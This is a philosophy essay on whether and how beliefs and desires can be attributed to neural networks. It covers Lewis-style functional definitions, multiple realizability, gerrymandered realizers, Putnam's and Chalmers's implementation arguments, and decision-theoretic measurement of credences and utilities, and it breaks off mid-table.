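# Attributing beliefs and desires to neural networks: multiple realizability and gerrymandered realizers

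## Defining belief and desire by what they do

People explain one another's actions by citing beliefs and desires. Anna, for example, took an umbrella because she believed that it was raining and wanted to stay dry. Functionalism, a family of views in the philosophy of mind that took shape in the 1960s, uses this pattern of explanation to define beliefs and desires. One of Anna's states counts as the belief that it is raining because of its causes (rain on the window, a forecast), its effects (reaching for the umbrella) and its interactions with her other mental states. This definition doesn't specify what the state is made of, and many functionalists would accept almost any material.

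On that view, an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, would have beliefs and desires if something in it did what beliefs and desires do. But a definition of this form may be too easy to satisfy. A system complicated enough to hold a conversation has an enormous number of internal states and even more ways of grouping them. Quite a few of these groups may fit the definition, including some whose members have nothing in common except that together they fit it. If so, observing what a network does may not settle whether it has beliefs and desires, or which ones.

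A *role specification* defines a mental state by its typical causes, its effects and its relations to other mental states. The *realizer* is the physical or computational state that fills the role in a given system.

### From a theory to a definition

Defining beliefs and desires by their roles seems circular at first. The belief that it is raining leads someone to take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry, so the definition of the belief mentions a desire, and the definition of the desire will in turn mention beliefs. The standard solution builds on a 1929 paper in which Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, showed how to state a scientific theory without its special vocabulary. The American philosopher David Lewis turned this technique into a general method of definition in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) and applied it to words for mental states in *Psychophysical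 and Theoretical Identifications* (1972).

Take a theory of the mind with three lines:

1. Rain on the window causes the belief that it is raining.
2. A recent soaking causes the desire to stay dry.
3. The belief that it is raining and the desire to stay dry together cause taking an umbrella, and neither does so alone.

Imagine a reader who understands "rain", "soaking", "umbrella" and "cause" but has never met the words "belief" and "desire". First join the three lines into one sentence, and write *b* for the belief and *d* for the desire:

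T[b, d] is the theory that rain on the window causes b, a recent soaking causes d, and b and d together cause a person to take an umbrella, though neither does so alone.

Next put variables where the unfamiliar terms stood. The result, T[x, y], is neither true nor false by itself. Some pairs of states satisfy it and others do not, and a pair that does is a realization of the theory. Last, add "there are" at the front:

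∃x ∃y T[x, y]

The *Ramsey sentence* of the theory is "There are two states such that rain on the window causes one, a soaking causes the other, and the two together cause taking an umbrella." It contains no mental vocabulary, but everything the original theory implies about rain, soakings and umbrellas also follows from it, so the two are equally good for predicting who will take an umbrella.

A sentence without the word "belief" cannot explain what "belief" means, however. The logician Rudolf Carnap proposed to add a conditional: if some pair satisfies T, then b and d are such a pair. That leaves open which pair the words name when several satisfy it. Lewis wanted a full definition, and got one by requiring that there be exactly one:

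b = the x such that, for some y, the pair (x, y) satisfies T and no other pair does.

In symbols, with ι for "the", b = ιx ∃y ∀u ∀v (T[u, v] ↔ (u = x ∧ v = y)). The definition of d has the same form, with the places exchanged. This removes the circularity by defining belief and desire together. Block points out in *Troubles with Functionalism* that Lewis's definitions eliminate the mental words but keep the words for inputs and outputs. The definitions therefore connect to the world only through inputs and outputs.

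The toy theory needs those ends to distinguish belief from desire. If we remove lines 1 and 2 and keep only the third, x and y play the same role. Any pair of states that satisfies the formula still satisfies it when swapped, so there is no longer a fact about which state is the belief.

Lewis's account of real minds started from common-sense psychology, meaning all the commonly known platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and movements affect one another. He required only that most of them be true, to allow for a few mistakes. He later dropped the idea that one could simply collect these platitudes. His *Reduction of Mind* treats the theory as tacit, like a speaker's knowledge of grammar. Because there are as many beliefs as there are propositions to believe, he treated belief as one relation between people and propositions, rather than giving each belief its own entry in the theory.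 Temperature similarly relates objects to numbers. A whole system of states, matched to contents in an orderly way, therefore has to fill the role.

### When more than one set of states fits

Suppose an engineer builds a machine to satisfy the three lines. A moisture sensor on the window switches on circuit A, getting soaked switches on circuit B, and an arm picks up the umbrella when both are on. A's being on and B's being on are the realizers. By Lewis's definitions, the first is the belief and the second is the desire, so an investigator who has found what fills each role has nothing further to decide. Lewis compared this to a detective who tells a story about three conspirators, X, Y and Z. When the listeners learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of nobody else, they have learned who X, Y and Z are.

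Few people would say the umbrella machine has a belief. The natural explanation is that three lines are far too few, since a real belief responds to many kinds of evidence and serves many desires. Adding lines makes the theory stronger, which, as Lewis noted, lowers the risk that it has several realizations but raises the risk that it has none.

Now suppose circuit A drives the arm through a relay, A′. Rain switches on A′ by way of A, and A′ together with B moves the arm. Both (A, B) and (A′, B) therefore satisfy T. Which circuit's state is the belief?

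Lewis at first held that if two sets of states realize the theory, its terms name nothing. He saw no non-arbitrary way to choose between two realizations, and he thought it reasonable to hope that a good theory would have only one. In the detective's case, if the story turned out to be true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and equally true of Green, White and Scarlet, he was inclined to call it false. If nothing fit the theory perfectly, he thought its terms should name whatever came nearest, provided that it came near enough and nothing else came equally near. By the time of *Reduction of Mind*, he thought it might be better, sometimes or always, to call a term with two equally good candidates "ambiguous in reference". That view suits the relay case rather well, since it seems excessive to deny the machine a belief because its wiring has two stages.

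Lewis's hope for a unique realization depended on the theory's old vocabulary including any word already understood, and on those words keeping their ordinary meaning when applied to hidden things as well as visible ones. He wrote that he would not be surprised if someone who tried to interpret theoretical terms in a purely observational language had trouble with multiple realizations. A theory of mind anchored only by a system's input and output text comes close to that case.

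### The octopus and the Martian

*Multiple realizability* is the thesis that different kinds of physical or computational state can realize the same mental state. Hilary Putnam gave the classic argument for it in *The nature of mental states* (Putnam 1975), which opposes the view that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. A defender of that view has to find one such state that every creature in pain is in, whether mammal, reptile, octopus or extraterrestrial, and that no physically possible creature incapable of pain could be in. Putnam granted that such a state could exist, since evolution produced nearly the same eye twice, in octopuses and in mammals, from different kinds of cells. But the brain-state theorist makes the same claim for every psychological state, so one counterexample would refute the theory. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that hunger, for example, has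 different physical correlates in an octopus and in a mammal.

In his 1980 article "Mad Pain and Martian Pain", Lewis imagined a Martian that avoids injury and struggles to make pain stop, as people do, but has a hydraulic mind. When it is in pain, cavities in its feet inflate. Lewis concluded that the Martian is in pain, and that "pain" refers to one state in humans and another in Martians. Putnam preferred to identify pain with the functional state that the two species share, a difference Lewis thought was mostly about naming.

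The same article describes a madman, a human whose pain turns his thoughts to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers. According to Lewis, he is in pain too, because he is in the state that *typically* fills the pain role in humans. Roles are thus relative to a kind of creature. It is not obvious whether the relevant kind for a neural network would be copies of the same model, models with the same design, or all models trained on human text.

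In Putnam's paper, the brain-state theorist could try to save the theory by defining "the octopus's state or the mammal's state" as a single physical state. Putnam replied that such a manoeuvre "does not have to be taken seriously". That is a fair reply to the brain-state theorist, but the functionalist has to deal with the same manufactured states, because a role specification mentions only causes and effects and doesn't rule out states defined with an "or". Putnam also remarked in passing that everything is a probabilistic automaton (a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another) under some description. He later built an argument against functionalism on a similar thought.

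### What a neural network contains

A neural network is a long calculation. Its *weights* are numbers set during training that usually stay fixed while the model is in use. A large model has billions of them. For each input, the network computes more numbers, called *activations*, in a series of stages called *layers*. Each layer works mainly on the results of earlier layers.

A language model takes text as input and outputs a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. A surrounding program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, adjusting its weights to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. They then train it on examples of good answers and on scores for its own answers, which makes it an assistant that follows instructions and carries out tasks.

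The realizer of a belief could be in a model's weights or in its activations. If a model has a standing belief that Paris is the capital of France, the weights must carry it, because the activations for one input disappear when the calculation ends. A belief about the current conversation would be in the activations. The model's behaviour, in the strictest sense, is the rule that maps each possible input text to a set of output probabilities, and different internal calculations can compute the same rule.

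### Four situations that are easy to confuse

Take a model that receives a weather report and answers whether to pack an umbrella.

Suppose engineers train two such models from different random starting weights. In one, a group of activations in layer 12 rises when the report implies rain and pushes the answer towards "yes". In the other, a group in layer 20 plays the same role. These are *different realizers in different systems*, as with Putnam's octopus, and they are not a problem, since each model may have a definite realizer of its own. Some of the variety may come only from how an observer describes the systems. Lewis imagined two calculators of identical design, each with a switch that selects the register for the carried number. It would be misleading to say that register A plays the role in one and register B in the other, because in both the role is played by whichever register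 the switch selects. Two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons are a similar case.

The relay machine also illustrates how one system can contain several candidate realizers. A single model might have one pattern in layer 12 and another in layer 20 that both rise with reports of rain and affect the answer. As long as they rise and fall together, the choice between them hardly matters. But suppose a user instructs the model to lie about the weather, and the pattern in layer 12 still follows the report while the one in layer 20 now follows the coming answer. Both are still plausible candidates for "what the model believes", and the original role specification may not settle which one is the belief. Edward Elliott, a philosopher at Notre Dame, calls this kind of tie occupant indeterminacy in *Of Mice and Madmen*. It arises when distinct sets of physical states occupy the same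 combined role.

An investigator might at least find both patterns in that example and recognise them again, which is not true of *gerrymandered realizers*. To construct one, an investigator could run the model on a million weather reports, record the complete activations each time, and list all those that occurred when the report implied rain and the model answered "yes". The rain belief is then defined as being in any one of the listed states. Rain reports lead to these states, and these states lead to the answer "yes", because the investigator chose them that way. The states need have nothing else in common, and the list is no guide to how the model will handle the next report.

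Philosophers describe what the list lacks as *naturalness*, the degree to which a property groups things by real similarity. Lewis called the property of being a club or a tub or a pub "an unnatural gerrymander". He also held that an excessively disjunctive property is not a cause of anything. When meat is fried in Footscray, the property of being either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora does not cause it to cook. If he is right, the list never occupied the role. This rules out the million-item list, but it helps less with a pattern that covers thousands of activations and needs a complicated formula to describe, because naturalness comes in degrees and nobody has said how much of it a belief requires. The problem also arises for humans. Elliott uses disjunctive physical types to argue that Lewis's own theory, because it relies on what is typical in a large population, lets any human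 being count as having any coherent set of beliefs and desires. He offers this as a reason to repair the theory, not to abandon it.

In the cases so far, the mental description is fixed and the question is which physical state fits it. The mental description itself is in doubt when several assignments of belief and desire fit the same behaviour, a problem Elliott calls role indeterminacy. For example, a chatbot that agrees with a user's mistaken claim about history may believe the claim and want to tell the truth, or disbelieve it and want to please the user. In general, one can construct alternative assignments by changing the beliefs and desires in ways that cancel out in action. Lewis tried to block this by holding that some contents are too unnatural for anyone to believe or desire. Elliott observes that this would not resolve ties between physical occupants, so the two problems need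 separate solutions. It would not help much with the chatbot either, since wanting to please people is entirely natural. For cases where several assignments remain equally good, a postscript by Lewis to *Radical Interpretation* offers two ways of speaking, which credit the subject either with only what all the assignments agree on or, more daringly, with everything that any of them contains.

In 1926, three years before his paper on theories, Ramsey described how to measure a person's degrees of belief and strengths of desire from their choices between gambles. This procedure is easy to confuse with the Ramsey sentence, which defines a state by its role. Because the procedure relies on behaviour, it is relevant to the chatbot's two explanations, but much less so to whether layer 12 or layer 20 holds the realizer.

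### The central argument

Put together, these pieces give an argument about what anyone can learn from a network's behaviour.

1. To have a belief or a desire is to have states that fill a certain role: they respond to evidence, combine with one another and produce action.
2. Behaviour, even a complete account of what the system would output for every input, constrains only the two ends of that role. It does not fix what happens in between.
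3. Many internal assignments fit the same two ends. Different states can fill the role, some of them gerrymandered, and different combinations of belief and desire can lead to the same outputs.
4. Behaviour alone therefore does not select one assignment from among those that fit.
5. So either attribution is cheap, in that a system has beliefs and desires as soon as some assignment fits its behaviour, or something beyond behaviour must select among the assignments.

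The argument depends heavily on the third premise. The umbrella machine and the million-item list make it plausible, but a richer role specification could reduce the number of assignments that fit, and proof and experiment are needed to determine by how much. The alternatives in the conclusion correspond to established positions. *Interpretationism* is the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best explain its behaviour, whatever is inside it. Its defenders would accept the first alternative but deny that it is as undemanding as it sounds, because "best explains" is a much higher standard than "fits". *Representationalism* takes the second alternative and holds that having a belief requires an internal state that carries the belief's content and has the right effects. A representationalist must then explain which internal states qualify and what evidence would show that a network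 has them.

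## Formal arguments that almost anything can fill a role

The number of internal assignments that fit the same behaviour depends on what an investigator may count as a single state. If any collection of states counts as one, almost any object has states that fill almost any role. Three short proofs, from 1928, 1988 and 2009, establish versions of this result, and philosophers have since tried to say which collections should not count.

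### Newman's theorem

In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman replied to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that people know only the structure of the unperceived world. By structure Russell meant a pattern of relations, whatever the related things are. Newman's illustration is a map of acquaintances, with one dot for each person and a line joining two dots exactly when the people they represent know each other. The map and the group therefore have the same structure.

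Suppose Ann knows Bob, Bob knows Cleo, Cleo knows Dev and Dev knows Ann, but the other two pairs have never met. Any four objects, such as a spoon, a stamp, a brick and the planet Mars, can be paired with these four people in that order. We can then define a relation R that holds between the spoon and the stamp, the stamp and the brick, the brick and Mars, and Mars and the spoon, and between no other pair. The objects, related by R, have the same structure as the four people, related by who knows whom.

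The proof works not just for these objects and the ring, but for any structure and any collection with the right number of members, because one can pair the members off with the elements of the structure and copy the relation across. Someone who claims only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure has therefore claimed only that the world contains the right number of things. R is the gerrymandered part, since it is just a list of pairs. Russell could not object to such a list, because his own logic defined a relation as a class of pairs.

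Newman's theorem does not make Lewis's definitions of belief and desire trivial as they stand. A Ramsey sentence also begins with "there are", but the umbrella theory has variables only for the two mental states. If "cause" became a variable too, the sentence would claim only that there are two states and some relation linking them to rain, soakings and umbrellas in the right order. That would be true of almost anything, because the relation could be defined by a list of the pairs it links. Newman similarly concluded that Russell could say something substantial about the unperceived world only if he allowed direct knowledge of at least one relation, which Newman called "causal proximity".

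### Putnam's rock

Sixty years later Putnam tried to get a comparable result while keeping causation. He used *finite-state automata*, abstract machines with a limited number of states and a table of rules for moving between them. The simplest take no input, and each of their states has one fixed successor. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam gives a proof that every ordinary object implements every such machine. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes the proof at length and criticises it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

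Take a machine with two states, A and B, in which A always leads to B and B always leads to A. Take also a rock, from 12:00 to 12:04. Let s₁ be the collection of all the complete physical states, specified in perfect detail, that the rock passes through in the first minute, and let s₂, s₃ and s₄ be the collections for the next three minutes. These collections do not overlap, because on Putnam's account the rock is never in the same complete state twice: radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it. With ∨ for "or", define two new states of the rock:

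a = s₁ ∨ s₃

b = s₂ ∨ s₄

The rock is in a for a minute, then b, then a, then b, for a minute each. If a counts as A and b counts as B, the rock has gone through the sequence ABAB, as the machine's table requires. Grouping the rock's states differently gives a different machine. In one such machine, A leads to B, B leads to C, and C leads to itself. If a is now s₁, b is s₂ and c is s₃ ∨ s₄, the rock runs that machine too over the same four minutes.

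The machine returns to A in the third minute, but the rock never returns to an earlier physical state. Putnam therefore used "or" to combine two unrelated collections of physical states into one state, to which the rock does return. The argument needs this step because without it he could match only machines that never repeat a state, and a machine with finitely many states must eventually repeat one.

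Putnam argued that the rock's being in *a* caused it to be in *b*. A being who knew all the mathematics and physics, the rock's state at one moment, and everything that would later impinge on it could work out that *b* came next. Chalmers replied that nobody is entitled to the information about later influences. If someone had kicked the rock at 12:01, it might have gone from *a* into a state that belongs to neither *a* nor *b*. Real implementation, he argued, requires a strong conditional, on which the system would go into *b* if it were in *a*, however it had come to be in *a*. This must be true of every line in the machine's table, including lines not used in the current run. Suppose the table also contains C → D and D → C. Putnam's four minutes match only one run of the machine, which Chalmers calls a trace, and don't determine which states of the rock are *c* and *d* or what the rock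 would do in them.

Chalmers then showed that an object can meet even these stricter demands fairly easily. It needs a *clock*, a part that passes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, a part that stays in whatever position someone leaves it. Take the machine with the four rules A → B, B → A, C → D and D → C. When the dial is at 1, odd ticks of the clock count as A and even ticks as B. When the dial is at 2, odd ticks count as C and even ticks as D. All four rules now hold reliably, and the rules for C and D hold even on a day when the dial stays at 1. Many ordinary objects contain something like a clock, and a mark on a rock can serve as a dial.

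Chalmers attributed the problem to the use of automata without inputs. Such an automaton can only go through one sequence of states until the sequence repeats, and nobody should expect a pattern this simple to describe a mind.

### Fixing the inputs and outputs

When an automaton takes inputs, one state can lead to several others depending on the input, and an interpreter can no longer assign everything at will. For example, a vending machine has to take real coins. Putnam accepted that a rock does not implement automata of this sort, but he thought that any object whose outputs depend on its inputs in the right way implements every automaton with the same input-output behavior.

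Chalmers illustrates what Putnam's theorem would imply with two programs. The first outputs zero whatever number it receives. The second exhaustively checks whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. If Putnam is right, a device built to run the first program also runs the second. Functionalists had hoped to distinguish minds from mere behaviour by what happens between input and output. But as Shagrir (2012) explains in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Putnam's theorem implies that an object with the right inputs and outputs would realize every algorithm that could connect them, so no difference in algorithm would distinguish it from a human being.

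Putnam's proof has the same fault here, since it covers only the inputs that the object happened to receive. Chalmers showed that adding an *input memory* fixes this. An input memory is a part that enters a different physical state for every possible sequence of inputs. We can then label the device's initial state as the automaton's initial state, and label the device's state after each sequence of inputs as the state that the automaton would reach according to its table. No physical state gets two labels, because each follows only one sequence of inputs. (A dial covers any states that the automaton could never reach from its starting point.) Every line of the table is then true of the device, and would have been true for any other inputs. The lazy program therefore implements the primality test if the device also keeps a list of the numbers it has received. Chalmers found this quite counterintuitive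 but thought that, for automata of this form, "we are stuck with it."

Peter Godfrey-Smith's version of the argument shows how ordinary the object can be. Schiller, in *The Swapping Constraint*, sets it out using Godfrey-Smith's example of a machine that sells Coke for 15 cents and takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins. The machine has three states: empty, holding 5 cents and holding 10 cents. Counting the start, there are fifteen different histories of up to three coins (1 + 2 + 4 + 8), and each leaves a physical object in a slightly different condition. To turn fifteen physical states into three, one groups them by history:

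| State of the machine | Coins inserted so far, in cents |
|---|---|
| Empty | none; 5+10; 10+5; 10+10; 5+5+5; 5+5+10 |
| Holding 5 cents | 5; 5+10+5; 10+5+5; 10+10+5 |
| Holding 10 cents | 10; 5+5; 5+10+10; 10+5+10; 10+10+10 |

A bucket of water can take the machine's place. Each coin that falls in leaves the water in a new state, and its ripples disturb the air in a way that depends on all the coins before it. Godfrey-Smith adds a device at the surface that converts these disturbances into the right outputs (nothing, a Coke, or a Coke and 5 cents in change). He calls such an interface a transducer layer; the retina is part of the human one. With this device, the bucket responds to coins as the machine does, and its inner states, grouped as in the table, also follow the machine's rules. For example, four histories of at most two coins leave the machine empty, and after each, a 5-cent coin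 takes the water into a state in the "holding 5 cents" row.

This version uses real coins and cans, so nearly all the gerrymandering is in how the internal states are grouped. Six states of the water count as one state, "empty", although no property of water groups them together. The device also counts many different ripples as one output. In *Online Papers*, Godfrey-Smith summarizes his 2009 article "Triviality Arguments Against Functionalism" as arguing that a mainstream functional description either applies trivially to any complex system or only describes behaviour.

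He also claims that, with a new transducer layer, any sufficiently complex system could duplicate the behaviour of an intelligent agent. This is harder to accept for a bucket of water, since a device that could turn ripples into conversation would have to do most of the intelligent processing itself. But the dilemma requires only that a system with the right behaviour automatically has states that fill the inner roles, and a language model already produces its outputs without any added device.

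Chalmers mentions another argument from functionalism to behaviourism, which doesn't rely on strange groupings. By a standard theorem, any two automata whose outputs depend on their inputs in the same way both implement the same simpler automaton, which also has that dependence. If we assume that when a simpler automaton is enough to produce the behaviour, any further structure is an irrelevant implementation detail, then two systems that behave alike have the same mental properties. To avoid this conclusion, a functionalist must reject that assumption or stop using automata of this kind to describe minds.

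### Causes and counterfactuals

Schiller explains why disjunctive states can't be banned outright. No physical system is in exactly the same state twice, so a genuine vending machine also has fifteen states where its table has three. Each time its wheel points to "empty", the atoms are arranged a little differently. Any mapping from a physical system to a machine's table groups many physical states into one, and the problem is to say which groups are acceptable.

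Requiring a causal connection excludes Newman's R, since the spoon has no effect on the stamp. It excludes the other constructions only if a disjunctive state cannot be a cause, as Lewis held. But then we must decide which states are too disjunctive before we can say what causes what, so the causal requirement relies on naturalness.

Requiring strong conditionals excludes Putnam's rock but admits the clock and dial, and the input memory. A further condition could require the inner states to be relevant to what the system does, which the stored list of numbers isn't. Chalmers considered this condition and doubted that it would work. The genuine primality tester always outputs zero, so its calculations make no difference to its output either, and the condition might exclude it too. Koons and Pruss argue that conditionals are not enough, and that the connections between inputs, outputs and mental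 states must be causal powers in the Aristotelian sense.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, disputes that counterfactuals matter. The paper replaces Putnam's original claim with the weaker one that, over a finite period, every open system (one exposed to outside influences) implements the trace of an automaton executing a program. If only what actually happens can matter to a mind, the trace should be enough. Tim Maudlin had earlier raised a related difficulty about consciousness. Disconnecting an idle part of a system changes some of its counterfactuals, yet it is hard to believe that this changes the system's experience. The point has some force for experience, but much less for belief. Anna's belief that it is raining consists partly in the fact that she would take an umbrella if she went out, even if she stays at home all day. A role specification consists largely of such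 conditionals.

### Parts that vary separately

Chalmers's main proposal is to use a different kind of automaton, the *combinatorial-state automaton*, whose overall state is a list of components. A table gives each component's next value as a function of the inputs and the components' present values. To implement one, a system must have a distinct physical region for each component, and the table's rules must hold for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur.

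Suppose a combinatorial automaton has two components, a belief about the weather (rain or sun) and a desire (to stay dry or to get wet), giving four combinations. Suppose also that a physical system has four undivided states, w, x, y and z, which succeed one another in the order the automaton specifies. One could define "believes it is raining" as w ∨ x and "wants to stay dry" as w ∨ y. The system would then follow every transition rule, yet no part of it would carry the belief as distinct from the desire. To block this, Chalmers requires each component to have its own region of the system. Without that condition, he notes, anything that implements the corresponding undivided automaton also implements the combinatorial one.

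An ordinary input memory also fails the requirement. If each of three components records only its own inputs, the record in one contains no information about the other two, and the labels become wrong when someone recombines components from different histories. To prevent this, each component must copy the full contents of all three at every step. The system then triples in size each time, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Gerrymandered implementations of complex combinatorial automata are therefore logically possible but almost certainly physically impossible. Chalmers thought that even these hypothetical systems should not count as implementations. He suggested requiring a uniform mechanism behind each rule, but left the details to others.

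This test gives strong protection against trivial attributions of belief when the role specification describes many interacting components, but very little when it describes few, since most systems implement some two-state automaton. Common-sense psychology is somewhere in between, because it implies that beliefs and desires can vary separately but leaves their inner workings almost entirely open. A single system may also pass the test for more than one automaton. Chalmers accepted this and thought that a computer running two sufficiently complex AI programs at once could have two minds.

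The condition of separate regions may also be too strict. In a computer with virtual memory, a variable's value moves around depending on where there is free space, and the machine tracks it with a pointer, so the variable has no fixed region. The problem is worse in neural networks, because one activation can contribute to many patterns at once. Investigators will therefore want to let components overlap. But if the alignment map (the rule for which activations count as which variable) can be arbitrarily complicated, a theorem much like Putnam's holds for neural networks as well.

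Schiller proposes restricting which physical states can be grouped together. Two physical states count as the same computational state only if swapping one for the other would not disturb the system's later behavior. If a real vending machine has received the coins 5+10, and we replace its exact physical state with the one it would have had after 10+5, it still sells Coke. In the bucket, Schiller argues, a swap changes the later ripples, so someone would have to rebuild the device at the surface. This seems right for a device designed around a few particular histories. But if the device already converts the ripples correctly for every longer sequence of coins, a swap would lead only to ripples it can already handle, and the bucket would apparently satisfy the restriction.

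### Naturalness

A more direct approach is to require that the members of a group really resemble one another. Newman considered this defence on Russell's behalf and thought it would fail. He called a relation "fictitious" if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, as R does. His example has four events, named a, α, β and γ, and a structure in which a is related to each of the others and no other pair is related. Allowing only "real" relations would rule out one defined by listing the three pairs. But the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" picks out the same pairs without listing them. An investigator who had recorded a million activation states could do much the same by labelling some of them "R" in a file and defining the rain belief as being in a state labelled "R".

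To exclude such a relation, one has to say that it is real but trivial, and that only *important* relations count. Newman thought this absurd, because importance would then have to be one of the basic, unanalysable qualities of the world. In 1983 Lewis defended a similar view, that the naturalness of a property is objective and no more mysterious than the fact that some things resemble each other. On that view s₁ ∨ s₃ is a poor candidate for a single state, and so are the rows of the Coke table when they group states of water.

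The usual reply to requiring natural realizers is that naturalness comes in degrees and may favour systems like us. People would find human brain states natural, because they know them best, and would dismiss those of an octopus. Chalmers declined to use naturalness against Putnam because he saw no suitable objective line between natural and unnatural states, and whether a system has a mind ought to be an objective matter. Multiple realizability also requires realizers of independently *distinct* kinds, according to *Functional kinds in the special sciences* (2020), so a demand that all realizers of hunger resemble one another would exclude the cases that made functionalism attractive.

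But applying the demand for resemblance within each system, rather than between systems, answers the charge of favouritism fairly well. The inflated feet of Lewis's Martian resemble no human state, but in a hydraulic creature they are a simple physical condition with uniform effects. A pattern of activations could likewise be a simple feature of the network while resembling nothing in a brain. The six "empty" states of the bucket fail the demand because they share nothing relevant to how water moves.

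It helps less with the problem that naturalness comes in degrees. Even within one network, how simple a pattern looks depends on whether the investigator describes it using single neurons, sums over many neurons or something more elaborate. Perhaps a defender of naturalness should accept that some systems are borderline believers, as many people already think insects are. Ranking candidate realizers by naturalness would still be useful without a sharp cut-off, because an investigator often has to choose between two in the same system, and one may be far more natural than the other.

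*Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* suggests a way to rank structures without appealing to importance. It argues that, other things being equal, a construct derived from an earlier theory is inferior to the structure it came from. The Coke table is such a construct. To decide which row a new state of the water belongs in, we have to consult the vending machine's rules, so we can't learn more about the bucket from the grouping than we could from those rules.

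### Functions from training or use

The remaining restriction appeals to what a state is *for*. On the historical version, a state's function depends on why states of its type survived natural selection or learning. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* illustrates this with frogs. If a kind of brain activity helped ancestral frogs reproduce by carrying information about flies, carrying that information is its function in today's frogs, and the activity represents flies. Several philosophers apply the same account to neural networks, with training in place of evolution. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* defends a historical condition on functions in general, against the philosopher Robert Cummins, who held that a structure can have a function that played no part in its origin.

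Requiring a history of selection excludes the rock, since nothing ever preserved it for alternating between a and b. The requirement is less decisive about a trained model, because training adjusts every weight that affects the answer. Training would have favoured both the pattern in layer 12 that tracks the weather report and the pattern in layer 20 that tracks the coming reply, provided that both helped. The view also implies, awkwardly, that an exact duplicate of a trained network that arose by accident would have no functions or beliefs, though it would answer every question in the same way.

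*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* prefers what it calls deployment functions. A system has the function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function, whether or not anyone understands the component. For example, Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans did not know this, but on the paper's account, forming those plates was the minerals' function. Likewise, a chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only rewarded it for predicting the next word.

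The account suits engineers well, since they mostly want to know why a model succeeds or fails at its present task. But it allows a fairly wide range of realizers. If a shopkeeper installs Godfrey-Smith's bucket and sells Coke from it, the bucket acquires the function of selling Coke, and the water contributes to that function. The shopkeeper's intentions don't determine whether six states of the water make up one component.

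### Which restrictions behaviour can check

A complete account of a system's behaviour includes the counterfactuals about what it would output for each possible input, which is enough to reject the claim that a rock is a vending machine. A tester who can try only some of the inputs sees a sample of that behaviour, which may not be representative.

No behavioural test can check the restrictions on inner states, so none would distinguish Chalmers's lazy program from his laborious one. To find out whether inner states cause one another, vary separately or form natural groups, an investigator has to look inside the system and usually change something there. Applying the historical account of function requires records of training. Deployment functions depend on facts about the users, which are easy to find out for the whole system but not for its components.

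Behaviour does set a minimum number of distinguishable internal conditions. Any device that sells Coke by the rules above needs at least three, because a 10-cent coin produces nothing in one, a Coke in another and a Coke with change in the third. But no one can tell from any sequence of coins whether those conditions are three positions of a wheel or three rows of water states.

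## What choices reveal about beliefs and desires

If Anna takes an umbrella, she may think rain quite likely and slightly dislike getting wet, or think it unlikely and hate getting wet. One choice can't tell us which explanation is right, but a long series of well-designed choices might, even if it reveals nothing about which of her internal states realize the belief and the desire.

Decision theory makes the problem precise by assigning numbers to beliefs and desires. A *credence* is a degree of belief, usually modelled as a probability from 0 to 1, and a *utility* is a number for how strongly someone desires an outcome. To find the *expected utility* of an act, we take each possible situation, multiply Anna's credence in it by the utility of the act's outcome in that situation, and add up the results. On the standard theory, she prefers acts with higher expected utility. An investigator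 who sees only her preferences has to infer both her credences and her utilities from them.

### From gambles to numbers

Ramsey's "Truth and Probability" (1926) gives a procedure for measuring a person's credences and utilities from her choices. Anna's attitude to a gamble depends on both, so it seems that neither can be measured before the other. Ramsey starts with an event she doesn't care about in itself, such as a coin landing heads. She is offered a choice between "a holiday if heads, nothing if tails" and "nothing if heads, a holiday if tails". If she wants the holiday but is indifferent between the two gambles, her credence in heads must be 0.5, however strongly she wants the holiday.

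The coin then serves as a ruler for utilities. Let nothing have utility 0 and the holiday utility 1. If Anna is indifferent between a good dinner and the coin gamble on the holiday, the dinner has utility 0.5. A prize that she ranks level with a toss between the dinner and the holiday has utility 0.75, and so on. These utilities in turn measure her other credences. If she is indifferent between the 0.75 prize and "a holiday if it rains tomorrow, otherwise nothing", her credence in rain is 0.75. In general, when she is indifferent between α for certain and "β if q, otherwise γ", her credence in q is

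(u(α) − u(γ)) / (u(β) − u(γ)).

The statistician Leonard Savage did not need the coin in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He treated an act as something that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and proposed axioms for preferences among acts. Anna must be able to rank any two acts, and her rankings must not be circular. If two acts have the same result when it is sunny, her preference between them must depend only on their results when it rains. She must also rank outcomes in the same order whatever the weather. Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy these axioms and a few more technical ones, exactly one set of credences, together with a utility function, represents her as maximizing expected utility. The utility function is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales.

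Results of this kind are called representation theorems. Savage's theorem requires Anna to have an enormous range of preferences, including preferences about acts that could hardly exist, such as one that leaves her soaked by rain only if the day is dry. Its uniqueness claim also assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state and that credences and utilities combine by the expected-utility rule. If we drop either assumption, other credences and utilities fit the same choices.

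### Different numbers, same choices

Suppose Anna's credences in rain and sun are both 0.5. We can replace them with 0.8 and 0.2 if we also multiply all her utilities in rain by 0.625 and all her utilities in sun by 2.5.

| | Original numbers | Replacement numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain, in sun | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Utility of taking the umbrella in rain, in sun | 8, 6 | 5, 15 |
| Utility of leaving it in rain, in sun | 0, 10 | 0, 25 |
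| Expected utility of taking it | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

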